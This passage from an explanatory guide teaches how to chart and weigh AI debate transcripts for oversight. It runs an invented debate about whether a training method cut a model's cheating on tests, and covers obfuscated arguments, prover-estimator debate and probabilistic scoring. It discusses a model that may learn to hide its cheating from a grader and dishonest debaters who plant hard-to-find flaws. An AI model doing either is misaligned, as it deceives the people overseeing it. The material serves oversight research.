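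| (15N) | The instructions the grader used for each set of runs. | Not produced |
| [16] | The lab wrote the test tasks separately from the training tasks. | Debater A, round 1, quotation |
| (17) | The shared tasks account for the fall. | Debater B, rounds 1 and 2 |
| [18] | Twelve tasks appear in both the training set and the test set. | Debater B, round 1, quotation; repeated in rounds 2 and 3 |
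| (19G) | Once test tasks leak into training, the whole result is spoiled. | Debater B, round 2 |
| (20) | The shared tasks account for at most 12 of the 48 fewer flagged runs. | Judge's calculation |
| [21] | Each task had one run before M and one after. | The question |
| (22A) | The overlap affected the model's behaviour on those twelve tasks only. | Judge's assumption |
| [23] | Twelve tasks are 3% of the test. | Debater A, round 2 |
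| [24] | Flagged runs fell in all eight task groups. | Debater A, last round, quotation |
| (25N) | The results for the twelve shared tasks alone. | Not produced |

The chart has a top section and one smaller chart for each disputed sub-claim. Doubts are on the left and replies on the right. A plus sign joins claims that work only together, and a dotted line leads to evidence that nobody produced.

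```
TOP OF THE CHART

                      (1)
                       ^
        +---------+----+----+---------+
       (2)       (3)       (4)       (5A)

HOW OFTEN THE MODEL CHEATED

                      (2)
                       ^
        (8) ---------- |
         ^             |
     [9]+(10A)        (6)
                       ^
       (11) ---------- |
         ^             |
    [18]+(12G)        [7]

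THE GRADER'S STANDARD

                      (3)
                       ^
      (14A) ---------- |
         :             |
       (15N)         [13]

THE SHARED TASKS

       (17) --------- (4) ---+--- (20) answers 17
         ^             ^     |     ^
    [18]+(19G)       [16]    |  (6)+[18]+[21]+(22A)
         :                   |
       (25N)                 +--- [23] answers 17
                             +--- [24] answers 17
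```

Drawing the chart often shows that an entry needs rewording. The second sub-claim was originally that the grader did not change. When the judge tried to place B's objection (14A), they realized that the same grader could have applied a different standard, so they changed the sub-claim to refer to the standard.

Each doubt should point at the exact claim or step it attacks. B's distrust of the lab (11) concerns the step from the published counts [7] to the real counts (6). The objection about hidden cheating (8) concerns the next step, from flagged runs to cheating. If both pointed at the sub-claim instead, a reader might mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

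It is also easy to attach a reply to the wrong doubt. One way to check is to suppose the doubt is true and ask whether the fact in the reply would then be surprising. If it wouldn't, the reply belongs somewhere else. For example, Debater A mentions that flagged runs fell in all eight task groups [24] straight after defending the grader, so a judge might chart this as a reply to the objection about the rewritten instructions. But a more lenient grader would also flag fewer runs in every group. Entry 24 fits better as an answer to the claim about shared tasks, though it is weak even there, because twelve tasks could be spread over eight groups.

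A judge could lay this out in other ways. Palmer found Wigmore's charts forbidding and almost impossible to decipher, and had students use software that puts the text inside the boxes. Text in boxes is easier to read when there are few of them. With 25 propositions, numbers keep the chart compact, but the reader has to keep looking back at the key list. A judge could also write an outline with the sub-claims as headings. *Outlines, chronologies, and narrative* describes this as easier than charting, but harder to keep rigorous.

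### What the twelve shared tasks can explain

Once the objection about shared tasks has its own branch, the judge can work out how much it could matter. Flagged runs fell from 80 (20% of 400) to 32 (8% of 400), a drop of 48. Each shared task had one run before M and one after, so it can account for at most one of the 48, and the twelve shared tasks together can account for at most 12.

That maximum assumes that the grader flagged all twelve tasks before M and none afterwards. Even then, flagged runs on the other 388 tasks fell from 68 (17.5%) to 32 (8.2%), which leaves 36 of the total drop of 48 unexplained. If the grader had flagged the shared tasks at the overall 20% rate before M, it would have flagged only two or three of them, so they could explain at most two or three runs of the drop.

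Both debaters misjudged the size of the problem. A's figure of 3% is correct as a share of the tasks, but the shared tasks could explain up to 25% of the fall. B's rule that any leak spoils the whole result (19G) is much too strong, which is easy to see once the rule is written out.

The limit depends on the assumption that the overlap affected only those twelve tasks (22A). Other test tasks might be reworded copies of training tasks, or practice on the twelve might have changed how the model handles similar ones. In either case, more than twelve runs could be affected. B did not argue either possibility, and a judge who suspects one should add it as a new doubt rather than expand the old one.

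B can defeat the main claim only if causes other than M explain at least 24 of the 48 runs. The shared tasks explain at most 12, so a more lenient grader, hidden cheating or some other cause must explain at least 12 more.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a related, collaborative procedure for reducing complex disagreements to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. In the M debate, the judge has to do this alone, from a transcript in which neither side was trying to narrow the dispute.

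### Step 7: refine the chart

Roberts and Aitken suggest reading a finished chart in both directions. The word between two entries should be "because" going down and "therefore" going up. If "and then" fits better, the chart is listing events in order instead of giving reasons. For example, a column might say that the lab trained the model with M, then flagged runs fell, then B found the shared tasks. Every entry is true, but none is a good reason to believe the next. The first pair is the most misleading, because putting M first makes it look like the cause.

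The judge then checks the bottom of each branch for conclusions with no evidence under them, which Roberts and Aitken describe as "floating in mid-air". B's claim about the rewritten instructions (14A) is one. The objection about hidden cheating (8) is only half supported, because the quotation shows how the grader works but no evidence supports the claim that M taught the model to hide anything (10A).

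Every number on the chart should appear in the key list, and vice versa. An entry used more than once should keep the same number. For example, the quotation about shared tasks [18] appears in three places on the chart, and B refers to the overlap in every turn. The repeated number shows that the quotation is still one piece of evidence.

The finished chart also shows that the debaters didn't discuss each objection in proportion to how much it could explain. They kept returning to the shared tasks, which can explain at most a quarter of the fall. The objection about hidden cheating took up two sentences and got no reply, though it could in principle explain all 48 runs.

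If the debate were still running, the judge should ask A about hidden cheating and ask B to quote the grader's instructions. Michael and colleagues' human debates suggest that it is worth asking such questions before deciding. In 33% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, so the debaters couldn't respond to the judge's final reasoning. If a doubt has nothing opposite it on the chart, the judge has a good reason to ask for another round.

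## How far to break a question down

The invented debate about method M is about 230 words long, and its key list has 25 entries. The story debates that Michael and colleagues ran averaged about 1,000 words, so a chart of one at the same density would need more than 100 entries. Real transcripts may be less dense, but a judge still has to decide which parts to chart and how finely to divide them.

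### What charts of different sizes cost

The legal scholars Roberts and Aitken think 20 or 30 propositions are enough for real progress and 250 to 300 are about right for a decided case. They think a patient analyst could reach 1,000 or more for a famous trial. They don't say how long each proposition takes. If each takes five minutes, enough to word it, place it on the chart and check it once, the M debate takes about two hours to chart and a decided case takes 21 to 25 hours.

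One real mapping project took far longer per entry. The Society Library, a non-profit that maps public controversies, spent roughly 8,000 hours on the dispute over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant. Jamie Joyce, who runs the organisation, gives the figures in the Society Library's *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work* (2026). The map has 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence, so each took about 82 minutes on average. Those hours included research in more than 5,000 references, whereas a debate judge already has the transcript.

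| Propositions | At 5 minutes each | At 82 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.5 hours | 41 hours |
| 300 | 25 hours | 410 hours |
| 1,000 | 83 hours | 1,370 hours |

The figures in the five-minute column are probably too low for large charts. Thirty propositions form 435 possible pairs and 300 form 44,850, so each new entry in a larger chart has many more places where it might belong. Redrawing also takes time. Roberts and Aitken quote a hesitant chart-maker, Robertson, who saw new relationships each time he went over the material and warned that revision can become "a form of compulsive behaviour". Goodwin reports that Wigmore himself thought a strictly logical method of deciding cases would take too long for a court.

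### Deciding what to leave out

Roberts and Aitken point out that a lawyer doesn't have to chart a whole case, and can chart only the points in dispute or a single stretch of argument that is hard to follow. By the time Freddie Bywaters was tried for murdering Percy Thompson, nobody disputed that Bywaters had stabbed him. A lawyer charting the case can take the stabbing as given and concentrate on whether Thompson's wife Edith, who was Bywaters's lover, had encouraged it.

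Some cases have too many theories to chart them all. In *Hatchett v. Commonwealth of Virginia*, one of the two cases that Wigmore charted in detail, there were several possible killers, and the death could also have been accidental or natural. Roberts and Aitken count perhaps a dozen theories or more. Time spent on the twelfth theory leaves less time for the evidence on the first, so they start with each side's strongest theory and add others only if needed.

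If the chart is still too big for one page, the chart-maker can split it. A master chart shows the top two or three levels, and each sub-chart covers one part of the argument under its own heading, as in the M debate. Wigmore wanted to see the whole case at once, but Roberts and Aitken think a sheet crowded with symbols daunts even experienced readers. After a split, the same piece of evidence can appear in several sub-charts, so consistent numbering becomes more important.

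Roberts and Aitken leave the stopping point to the person drawing the chart, who judges when more work would add too little. A debate judge can make this more definite by asking whether dividing an entry further could change the verdict. Nobody has tested this rule, but the M debate shows how it would work. The quotation that gives the counts [7] needs nothing beneath it, because the judge can check it directly. The twelve shared tasks cannot defeat the main claim alone, so the branch about them can also stop where it is unless another cause turns out to matter.

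B's claim that the lab rewrote the grader's instructions (14A) could change the verdict, but until someone produces the instructions, breaking the claim down would only add more claims the judge cannot check.

Charting only the disputed points is riskier in AI debate than these legal examples suggest, because both debaters may overlook the same thing. If neither side discusses an assumption, such as 5A in the M debate, the judge can leave it without breaking it down further but should keep it on the chart.

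### A dispute about very large maps

In 2026 two writers disagreed about whether large argument maps defeat their own purpose. The blogger Scott Alexander began the exchange with *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, which explains why he rejects grant applications for mapping projects.

Alexander's example is a map with two circles, in which "lockdowns hurt the economy" supports "lockdowns are bad". The premise is true of some lockdowns and some economic measures. To reach the conclusion, someone has to estimate the harms and benefits and decide how to compare them, and a person who objects on civil-rights grounds may not care about the totals. A mapmaker can add circles for all of this, but Alexander suspects that with enough circles, people end up fighting the map instead of benefiting from it. He also thinks that disagreements are rarely caused by one false fact or one faulty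 step. He took part in a panel on why people disagree about AI risk, and the best answer it found was that some people trust theoretical arguments and others rely on the rule that things rarely change very fast.

Joyce replied in a Society Library essay that Anthropic's Claude rewrote in Alexander's style. Joyce argues that a map should contain the many questions beneath the lockdown claim, each with its own evidence and objections. Joyce also argues that maps are for people outside the argument, such as a council member who has to vote tomorrow, much as a trial record is for everyone except the lawyers who argued the case. Alexander had allowed that maps might help people with poor working memory, but Joyce answers that nobody can keep a thousand-entry argument in mind.

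A debate judge is the kind of outsider Joyce describes. But the Diablo Canyon map supports Alexander's point about size. It is too large to show on one screen, and the grant ran out before anyone finished it. The Society Library condenses its research into a "decision-making model" for officials, who then have to trust someone else's choice of what to include. Joyce reports that AI tools now build maps ten times as large. Maps therefore take less work to produce, but they are still as hard to read. Neither writer cites any measurement of whether large maps improve decisions.

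### Ten likely steps, and one wrong step in 300

The number of steps in an argument also affects how much a judge can trust it. Suppose a conclusion needs ten independent steps, each 90% likely to be right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To raise that chance to 90%, each step would have to be about 99% likely to be right. With 300 steps at 99% each, the chance that all are right is about 5%.

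Dividing a step does not in itself weaken an argument. If a step is 90% likely and someone divides it into two independent halves, each half must be about 95% likely. But a judge may give every box 90% out of habit, and then trust an argument less just because its chart has more boxes.

Multiplying the probabilities also fails if the steps are not independent. If ten steps, each 90% likely to be right, are always either all right or all wrong because a single mistake would ruin them all, the chance that all ten are right is 90%. If exactly one step is always wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of the ten, each step is still 90% likely to be right but the chance that all ten are right is zero. A chart that gives each entry its own probability looks the same in both cases.

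Random checks will probably miss a single wrong step in a long argument. If one of 300 steps is wrong and the judge checks ten at random, the chance of finding it is 1 in 30. The judge would have to check 150 steps for an even chance. If 30 of the 300 were wrong, ten checks would find at least one of them about two times in three. Random checks therefore work well only for short arguments and for arguments whose conclusions still hold despite a few mistakes.

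### An opponent who can point to the mistake

Debate is supposed to spare the judge this search. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, imagine one AI system writing a large change to a program while another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer traces through the function, and the reviewer objects to a single call to a software library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. The judge can now settle the dispute by checking the version, without understanding the rest of the program.

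In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little a judge needs to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, or single yes-or-no facts, that a judge must look up in the transcript or the original input to decide correctly. The honest debater must be able to force the right verdict whatever the other debater does.

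In this method, one debater writes out the result of every step in a computation. The other names a step whose result does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads only the number of that step, its result and the two inputs. For a computation of s steps, this takes log₂(s) + 3 bits, rounded up. The judge reads 12 bits for 300 steps, nine of them to identify the step, and 23 bits for a million steps.

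No method can do much better. Each bit the judge reads leads to one of two places, so 20 bits can lead to about a million places at most. If the answer depends on a million bits of input, the judge must read about 20 bits. Letting the judge choose places at random could save only about three. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that logarithmic checking of this kind is enough for essentially every problem in PSPACE, the class that the original debate proposal covered. The total can be several times 20, since a check that takes n³ steps on a million-bit input needs about 63 bits, but this is still a tiny fraction of the input.

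These figures do not measure a judge's working time. Each step in the proof is a logical operation on two bits, while a single step in a medical argument might take an hour to assess. The debater also has to write out the entire computation. A numbered key list saves the judge work in a similar but smaller way, because the debater can cite entry 14 and the judge doesn't have to search for it.

The proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the wrong step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when debaters have limits and whether debates between real language models need so little checking.

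### When neither debater can find the mistake

Earlier experiments with people had already shown why that assumption matters. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described debates they had run between people. Michael and colleagues note that these were mainly about simple physics questions with counterintuitive answers.

In each round of their format, the debaters supported their answers with smaller questions and answers, objected to each other's, and took one disputed item into the next round. Whoever won the last round won the debate. A debater lost a little of their score for choosing the next item, so the debate ended when neither thought dividing the question further was worth the loss. Because paid online judges were often inattentive, the researchers accepted only people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly. Judges also had to get at least one easy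 physics question wrong, so that the debates would still be hard for them.

The researchers changed the rules several times to block dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could make claims that were each true but misleading together, so the new rules let the opponent dispute the combination. On an evidence chart, this objection would be a doubt about the joined arrows. But Barnes and Christiano found no rule that dealt with what they called obfuscated arguments.

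An obfuscated argument is long and contains only a few wrong steps, and neither debater knows where they are. In a simplified example, the question is whether RSA-2048, a very large number, has any prime factors. The honest debater says it does, because a reliable test shows that the number is not prime, and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. Anyone who could always tell could find the factors by repeatedly narrowing the range, and no known method can factor numbers like this in a practical amount of time.

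Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss because, as far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. The flaw in such an argument seemed hard to find without going through the whole argument. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically", so it is unclear how well hidden they were.

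A debater can know that a conclusion is wrong without being able to find the flaw in the argument for it. For example, experienced physicists often recognise an answer using concepts and instincts built up over many problems. If an opponent divides the problem differently, into steps that a layperson can follow, those instincts may not help the physicist judge the steps. The physicist can then honestly say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

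The honest argument may look no better to the judge than an obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano show honest physics arguments that already had around 30 entries with less than half the tree filled in. To side with the honest debater at the bottom of such a tree, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable. A dishonest opponent can also claim that the honest argument contains a mistake they cannot find. If the judge checks a few steps, those steps will all be right in the honest argument, and almost certainly in the obfuscated one too.

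A tidy chart does not solve this problem. The wrong step looks sound to everyone, so the charts for both arguments can have a complete key list and evidence at the bottom of every branch. Suppose the honest debater objects that one of entries 31 to 60 must be false. If the judge attaches this doubt to a single entry, that entry will probably turn out to be fine. The doubt belongs on the joined arrows, because the objection is that the entries are not all true together.

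Separate probabilities would also hide how claims depend on each other. Barnes and Christiano describe a debater who thinks that claims A and B are each 50% likely but is sure that they cannot both be true. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 25% chance that both are true, when the right answer is zero. Their rules therefore had debaters give the probability of each claim assuming that the opponent's earlier answers were correct.

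A chart can still serve as a warning to the judge, because it shows how many steps must all be right for a conclusion to hold, and whether another line of argument reaches it without them. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust an argument only if random checks would reveal whether it was wrong, either because it is short or because it would take many mistakes to make it fail. A reader suggested having both debaters write out their full arguments first and then quote from each other's. Another commenter agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write out, and debate was meant to handle much larger ones.

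### Letting the doubting side give probabilities

In the prover–estimator protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, a debater can win without finding the mistake. One AI system, the prover, answers a question and argues for its answer. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the right answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward according to how far the estimator agrees with it.
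2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a few smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. If these probabilities imply a different figure for the larger claim, the prover gains if it predicted the direction of the change and loses if it predicted the opposite. Whatever one side gains, the other loses.
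5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and steps 2 to 4 repeat. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose the prover divides a false claim into ten smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and neither system knows which. In the older kind of debate, the opponent would have to pick the false one and would usually fail. Here the estimator can give each claim a 90% probability and still say that they are not all true. The prover must then find a claim for which 90% is badly wrong, but it will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover divides that claim in the same way, the next error is likely to be about one point. Rewards depend on the size of the error, so the prover gains very little from the obfuscation.

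Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, against any given prover, some estimator with comparable computing power can do this well on average. The proof guarantees comparable power only when each claim has few parts, because its bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. That factor is 64 for two parts and more than a billion for ten. The proof also constructs the estimator using the correct answers, which nobody has in practice, so it shows that a suitable estimator exists, but one would still have to be found through training.

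A dishonest estimator could use this freedom to defeat an honest prover's sound argument by slightly lowering its probabilities on many true claims. The protocol therefore guarantees success only for stable arguments, in which small chances of error in the parts produce only a small chance of error in the conclusion. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number that should be small.

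Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose that 200 of 300 studies do. The majority disappears only if at least 50 of those 200, a quarter, are wrong. In the worst case, a 25% chance of error in each favourable study overturns the conclusion every time, so ρ is 4. With a 1% chance of error in each, the risk to the conclusion is at most 4%. An argument that needs every one of its 300 steps is far less stable. If exactly one step is wrong each time, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has only a 1 in 300 chance of error, but the argument always fails, so ρ is 300.

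The protocol rejects sound arguments that are unstable, because they cannot be distinguished from obfuscated ones. Rejecting false arguments does not require stability, and an honest prover needs to find only one stable way to divide the question. Mathematical proofs are often unstable, since one wrong line can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical claims and use the protocol for claims that rest on accumulated evidence.

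The guarantee is also an average over many questions. The rewards push debaters towards correct answers during training, but any particular verdict could still be wrong. The original definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem, which a July 2026 revision corrected. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present the work as theory and leave experiments with language models for later.

A person with a transcript cannot run this protocol by hand, but they can ask how stable a charted argument is. If the conclusion depends on a long row of joined arrows, dividing the row further is unlikely to help, and it makes more sense to ask for evidence that avoids most of those steps. In the M debate, the lab could regrade all 800 runs with one set of instructions. If the fall in flagged runs remained, the judge would not need to work out whether the lab had changed the wording or what each version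 excused.

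## Getting from the chart to a verdict

A finished chart of the M debate shows which doubts are unanswered and which claims rest on a debater's word. The judge still has to decide which answer to believe. They can weigh the branches by eye, work out probabilities, score the chart with a formula, or compare each side's whole account of what happened.

### Weighing by eye

Wigmore expected people to weigh the evidence themselves and use the chart to record their judgments. They were to give each line a provisional strength mark while drawing, then review the whole chart and add a final mark to each. In a passage Goodwin quotes, Wigmore defended this method. He did not think logicians had found laws for combining a mixed mass of evidence, or were likely to, but he argued that a person who has tested each fact separately has at least "taken every precaution" to reach a belief rationally.

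The marks record judgments but don't combine them. If a claim has two strong supports and one serious doubt, Wigmore's system gives no rule for deciding what to believe. Schum points out that Wigmore expressed strength only in words and never explained how to combine them. Roberts and Aitken also worry that a passing impression starts to look like a settled fact once it has a symbol, which is another reason to leave the marks off the first drawing.

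A judge who has no rule for combining evidence may count branches, which is a poor way to measure support. Roberts and Aitken warn that a conclusion with five independent lines of support is not five times stronger than a conclusion with one, and may be no stronger at all. One reliable eyewitness will often outweigh five dubious alibi statements. In the M debate, the shared tasks have the largest branch, but they can explain at most a quarter of the fall in flagged runs. A branch grows when the debaters keep returning to a point or when the judge divides it into many parts. A debater who knew that the judge counted branches could split one argument into five.

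### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The judge multiplies their previous odds on the claim by this ratio to get their new odds. If the odds were even, evidence with a ratio of 4 raises them to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

Suppose the lab in the M debate regrades all 800 runs with a single set of instructions, and the fall in flagged runs remains. For simplicity, this example ignores the shared tasks and allows only three explanations: M reduced cheating, the grader became more lenient, or the model learned to hide its cheating. If M reduced cheating, the fall was certain to remain. If the grader had become more lenient, the fall would have disappeared. If the model had learned to hide its cheating, the fall would also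 remain, because both gradings relied only on what the model wrote. If A is wrong, the judge thinks there is a one in four chance that hidden cheating explains the original fall. The regrade's likelihood ratio is therefore 1 divided by ¼, which is 4.

Now suppose A quotes a second check. In one version, engineers inspect the code the model produced and also find less cheating. If M had not reduced cheating, the inspection would still have found less cheating one time in four, whatever the real explanation. Its ratio is also 4, and its errors are independent of the regrade's, so the judge can multiply the two ratios. The odds that M reduced cheating become 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

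In the other version, an outside team regrades the same runs, again reading only what the model wrote. On its own, this check would also have had a ratio of 4. But after the first regrade, A can be wrong only if the model is hiding its cheating, and the outside team would miss that too, so the odds stay at 4 to 1.

| Explanation | At the start | After one regrade | After two regrades | After one regrade and a code inspection |
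|---|---|---|---|---|
| M reduced cheating | 50% | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| The grader became more lenient | 37.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The model learned to hide its cheating | 12.5% | 20% | 20% | 6% |

The outside team did its own work, but its result isn't independent for the judge's purposes, because the same thing could make both regrades wrong. A repeated number on the key list shows that a quotation appears twice, but not that two quotations share a weakness. To find shared weaknesses, the judge has to ask what could have produced both results if the claim were false.

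Double counting lowers a judge's average score. Under the scoring rule that Michael and colleagues used, leaving aside the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who stays at fifty-fifty scores −1. A judge who says 80% and is right 80% of the time averages −0.72. A judge who counts the same evidence twice and says 94% is still right only 80% of the time and averages −0.89, which loses more than half of the improvement over fifty-fifty.

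Even starting odds are fair in an experiment that randomly assigns the right answer to one of the debaters, but outside experiments the judge has to choose the starting odds. Roberts and Aitken add that the two claims in a likelihood ratio must exclude each other but need not cover every possibility. If one debater accuses the butler and the other the gardener, odds of 4 to 1 for the butler do not mean an 80% chance that the butler did it, because the cook could have done it. A ratio also depends on what else the judge knows. A DNA match is much weaker evidence once the judge learns that the suspect has a sibling who could have committed the crime.

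### The witnesses against Sacco

In the most thorough attempt to combine a Wigmore chart with probabilities, Schum and the statistician Jay Kadane analyzed the murder case against Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti. A Massachusetts jury convicted the two anarchists in 1921 of killing a payroll guard during a robbery. The state executed them in 1927, and people still argue about whether they were guilty. Schum and Kadane charted 395 items of evidence, 226 from the trial and 169 that emerged later, and split the chart into 28 parts.

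Only 164 of the items bore directly on the charge. The other 231 helped to show how far to trust those 164. For example, a factory worker called Pelser testified that he heard shots, looked out of a window and saw a man he identified as Sacco. A colleague testified that Pelser had dived under a workbench when the shooting began. The colleague's testimony bears only indirectly on who killed the guard, but if the colleague was right, Pelser could not have seen the man he identified.

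Nobody has statistics on events that happen once, so Schum and Kadane used this second kind of evidence to estimate how reliable each witness was. Their formula for Pelser's testimony can be rearranged as follows:

likelihood ratio = h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Here h is the probability that Pelser would report seeing Sacco if Sacco was there, and f is the probability that he would report it if Sacco was not. The remaining term, p, is the probability that Sacco was at the scene even though he did not shoot the guard.

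With invented values of h = 0.8, f = 0.1 and p = 0.05, the ratio is about 5.9. Raising h to 0.9 only increases it to 6.4, but cutting f to 0.01 increases it to 16. Schum found many surprises of this kind, where a large change in one estimate hardly affects the result and a tiny change in another affects it greatly. Here, it is more useful to ask how often Pelser would have identified the wrong man than how good he was at recognising the right one. Even if he never made a false identification, the ratio could not exceed 20, because Sacco might have been there innocently.

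A second witness, Wade, said only that he saw a man who "looked like" Sacco. If Sacco was there, someone who looked like him was there, so a judge who fully believes Pelser learns nothing from Wade. Wade's testimony matters only to the extent that Pelser may be wrong. Suppose Wade is as reliable as Pelser in the first calculation, and there is a 10% chance that a lookalike was present if Sacco was not. Wade's ratio is then about 4.0 on its own, but only 2.2 after Pelser has testified.

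Evidence can also be stronger in combination. The prosecution said that the fatal bullet came from Sacco's pistol, but someone else might have fired it. Evidence that Sacco fired that pistol during the robbery would make this less likely, so the two pieces of evidence have more force together than separately. A chart shows such a pair with joined arrows, and the judge should estimate one ratio for both.

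Schum and Kadane tried different estimates to see what conclusion each set of beliefs about the witnesses would lead to, but Schum doesn't give overall odds that Sacco was guilty. A debate judge can test estimates the same way on a small scale by changing the least certain number and checking whether the verdict changes.

### Bayesian networks

Likelihood ratios soon become too complicated to work out by hand as more evidence is combined. Schum found the task unmanageable until a doctoral student, Anne Martin, wrote a program to do it. Most people now use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with the probabilities needed for the calculation. Each box is a question with a set of possible answers. Arrows run to it from the questions that directly affect its answer, and a table gives the probability of each answer for every combination of answers to those questions.

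The calculation about the regrades is a small Bayesian network. One box holds the three possible explanations, and an arrow runs from it to each test result. When the judge enters a result, software updates the probabilities of all the explanations. The software leaves the odds unchanged after the second regrade because both regrades depend on the same box in the same way.

The arrows in a Bayesian network usually point from a possible cause to its effects, while Wigmore's point from the evidence to the conclusion. A missing arrow on a Wigmore chart means that nobody has argued for a connection, but in a Bayesian network it means that one thing does not directly affect another, and the calculation relies on this. A judge who copies a chart's lines into a network may therefore treat many things as independent when nobody has considered whether they are.

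Dawid, Dotto and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of graphical methods*, drew both Wigmore charts and Bayesian networks for the first trial over the 2007 murder of Meredith Kercher, a student in Perugia. They concluded that Wigmore charts suit lawyers, because the charts display arguments, and that Bayesian networks suit forensic scientists, who need to know how results depend on one another. Hepler, Dawid and Leucari (2007), in *Object-oriented graphical representations of complex patterns of evidence*, tried to combine the best features of the two. One way to keep a Bayesian network readable is to build it from smaller ones, much as a master chart refers to sub-charts.

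The main drawback is the number of estimates required. A yes-or-no question that depends on three others needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Roberts and Aitken stress that the results are only as good as the estimates behind them, and that a precise figure can give a false sense of finality. In *R v Adams*, a rape case that turned on DNA evidence, the English Court of Appeal twice condemned attempts to have jurors use formal mathematics, because jurors are supposed to rely on common sense. Leclerc and colleagues describe probabilistic networks as a growing challenge to Wigmore's method, but the Royal Statistical Society's *Graphical modelling approaches for decision making in statistics and law (Meeting summary)* notes that lawyers and forensic scientists have made limited use of such models.

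### Scoring the chart with a formula

Researchers in argumentation theory, who study how arguments support and defeat one another, have devised rules that turn a chart directly into scores. One widely used rule is DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. Every claim starts with a base score b between 0 and 1. The rule combines the scores of its supporters into a total support S, and those of its attackers into a total attack A:

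S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

If support is at least as strong as attack, the final score is b + (1 − b)(S − A). If attack is stronger, it is b − b(A − S). The calculation starts at the bottom of the chart and works up, so a doubt that has been greatly weakened by a good reply has little effect on the scores above it.

In the branch about shared tasks, for example, the claim that most of the fall remains without those tasks (4) has a base score of 0.5. The quotation that the lab wrote the test tasks separately [16] supports it and scores 0.6. The doubt attacking it, that the shared tasks account for the fall (17), also scores 0.6, so support and attack cancel and claim 4 stays at 0.5. The judge's calculation that the shared tasks explain at most 12 of the 48 runs (20) attacks the doubt and scores 0.9. Adding it lowers the doubt to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.06, which raises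 claim 4 to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.06) = 0.77.

That 0.77 is not a probability, because nobody derived the formula from how often claims with a given score turn out to be true. The formula also doesn't account for overlapping evidence. A claim with a base score of 0.5 and one supporter at 0.8 ends at 0.90, and entering the same supporter twice raises the score to 0.98.

The formula does even worse with claims that must all be true. The main claim in the M debate needs all four of its sub-claims. If three score 0.9 and the fourth scores 0, the main claim still scores above 0.99, because the formula treats the sub-claims as separate reasons that can make up for one another. Counting the fourth's failure as an attack with a score of 1 only lowers the main claim to about 0.5, when it should be close to zero. A judge who applies DF-QuAD should use it only to score each sub-claim from the arguments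 below it, then check that every sub-claim holds.

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) tested the rule with AI judges on 2,186 questions about six collections of real debates. An AI system first wrote arguments from each speaker's point of view, then further arguments for and against those. An AI judge was right 73.9% of the time when it read only this list of arguments, and 75.1% of the time when it also received a graph of how they connected. Applying DF-QuAD to the same graph, with no judge making the final decision, was right 78.4% of the time.

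The graph helped the AI judge very little, and some of that help may have come from two things the judge received along with it: scores for each argument and a second AI system's estimate of the answer. When the graph had only one level of arguments, the judge did slightly worse than one that read plain text (74.8% against 75.1%).

Much of DF-QuAD's accuracy also came from that estimate, which it used as the main claim's base score. The second system was right 77.0% of the time without any graph, so the arguments added only 1.4 percentage points. When Han and colleagues replaced its estimate with a neutral 0.5, accuracy fell to 74.8%. The arguments helped most when the system had been unsure. When it had been at least 80% confident, they corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. An earlier method used the same kind of formula but generated its own arguments instead of starting from what the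 speakers said, and it was right only 64.6% of the time.

In this experiment, an answer counted as right if it matched how the debate ended: which side won over more of an audience, whether a petitioner won in the US Supreme Court, or what Wikipedia's editors decided to do with an article. An AI system could therefore do well by predicting that an audience would be persuaded by a bad argument.

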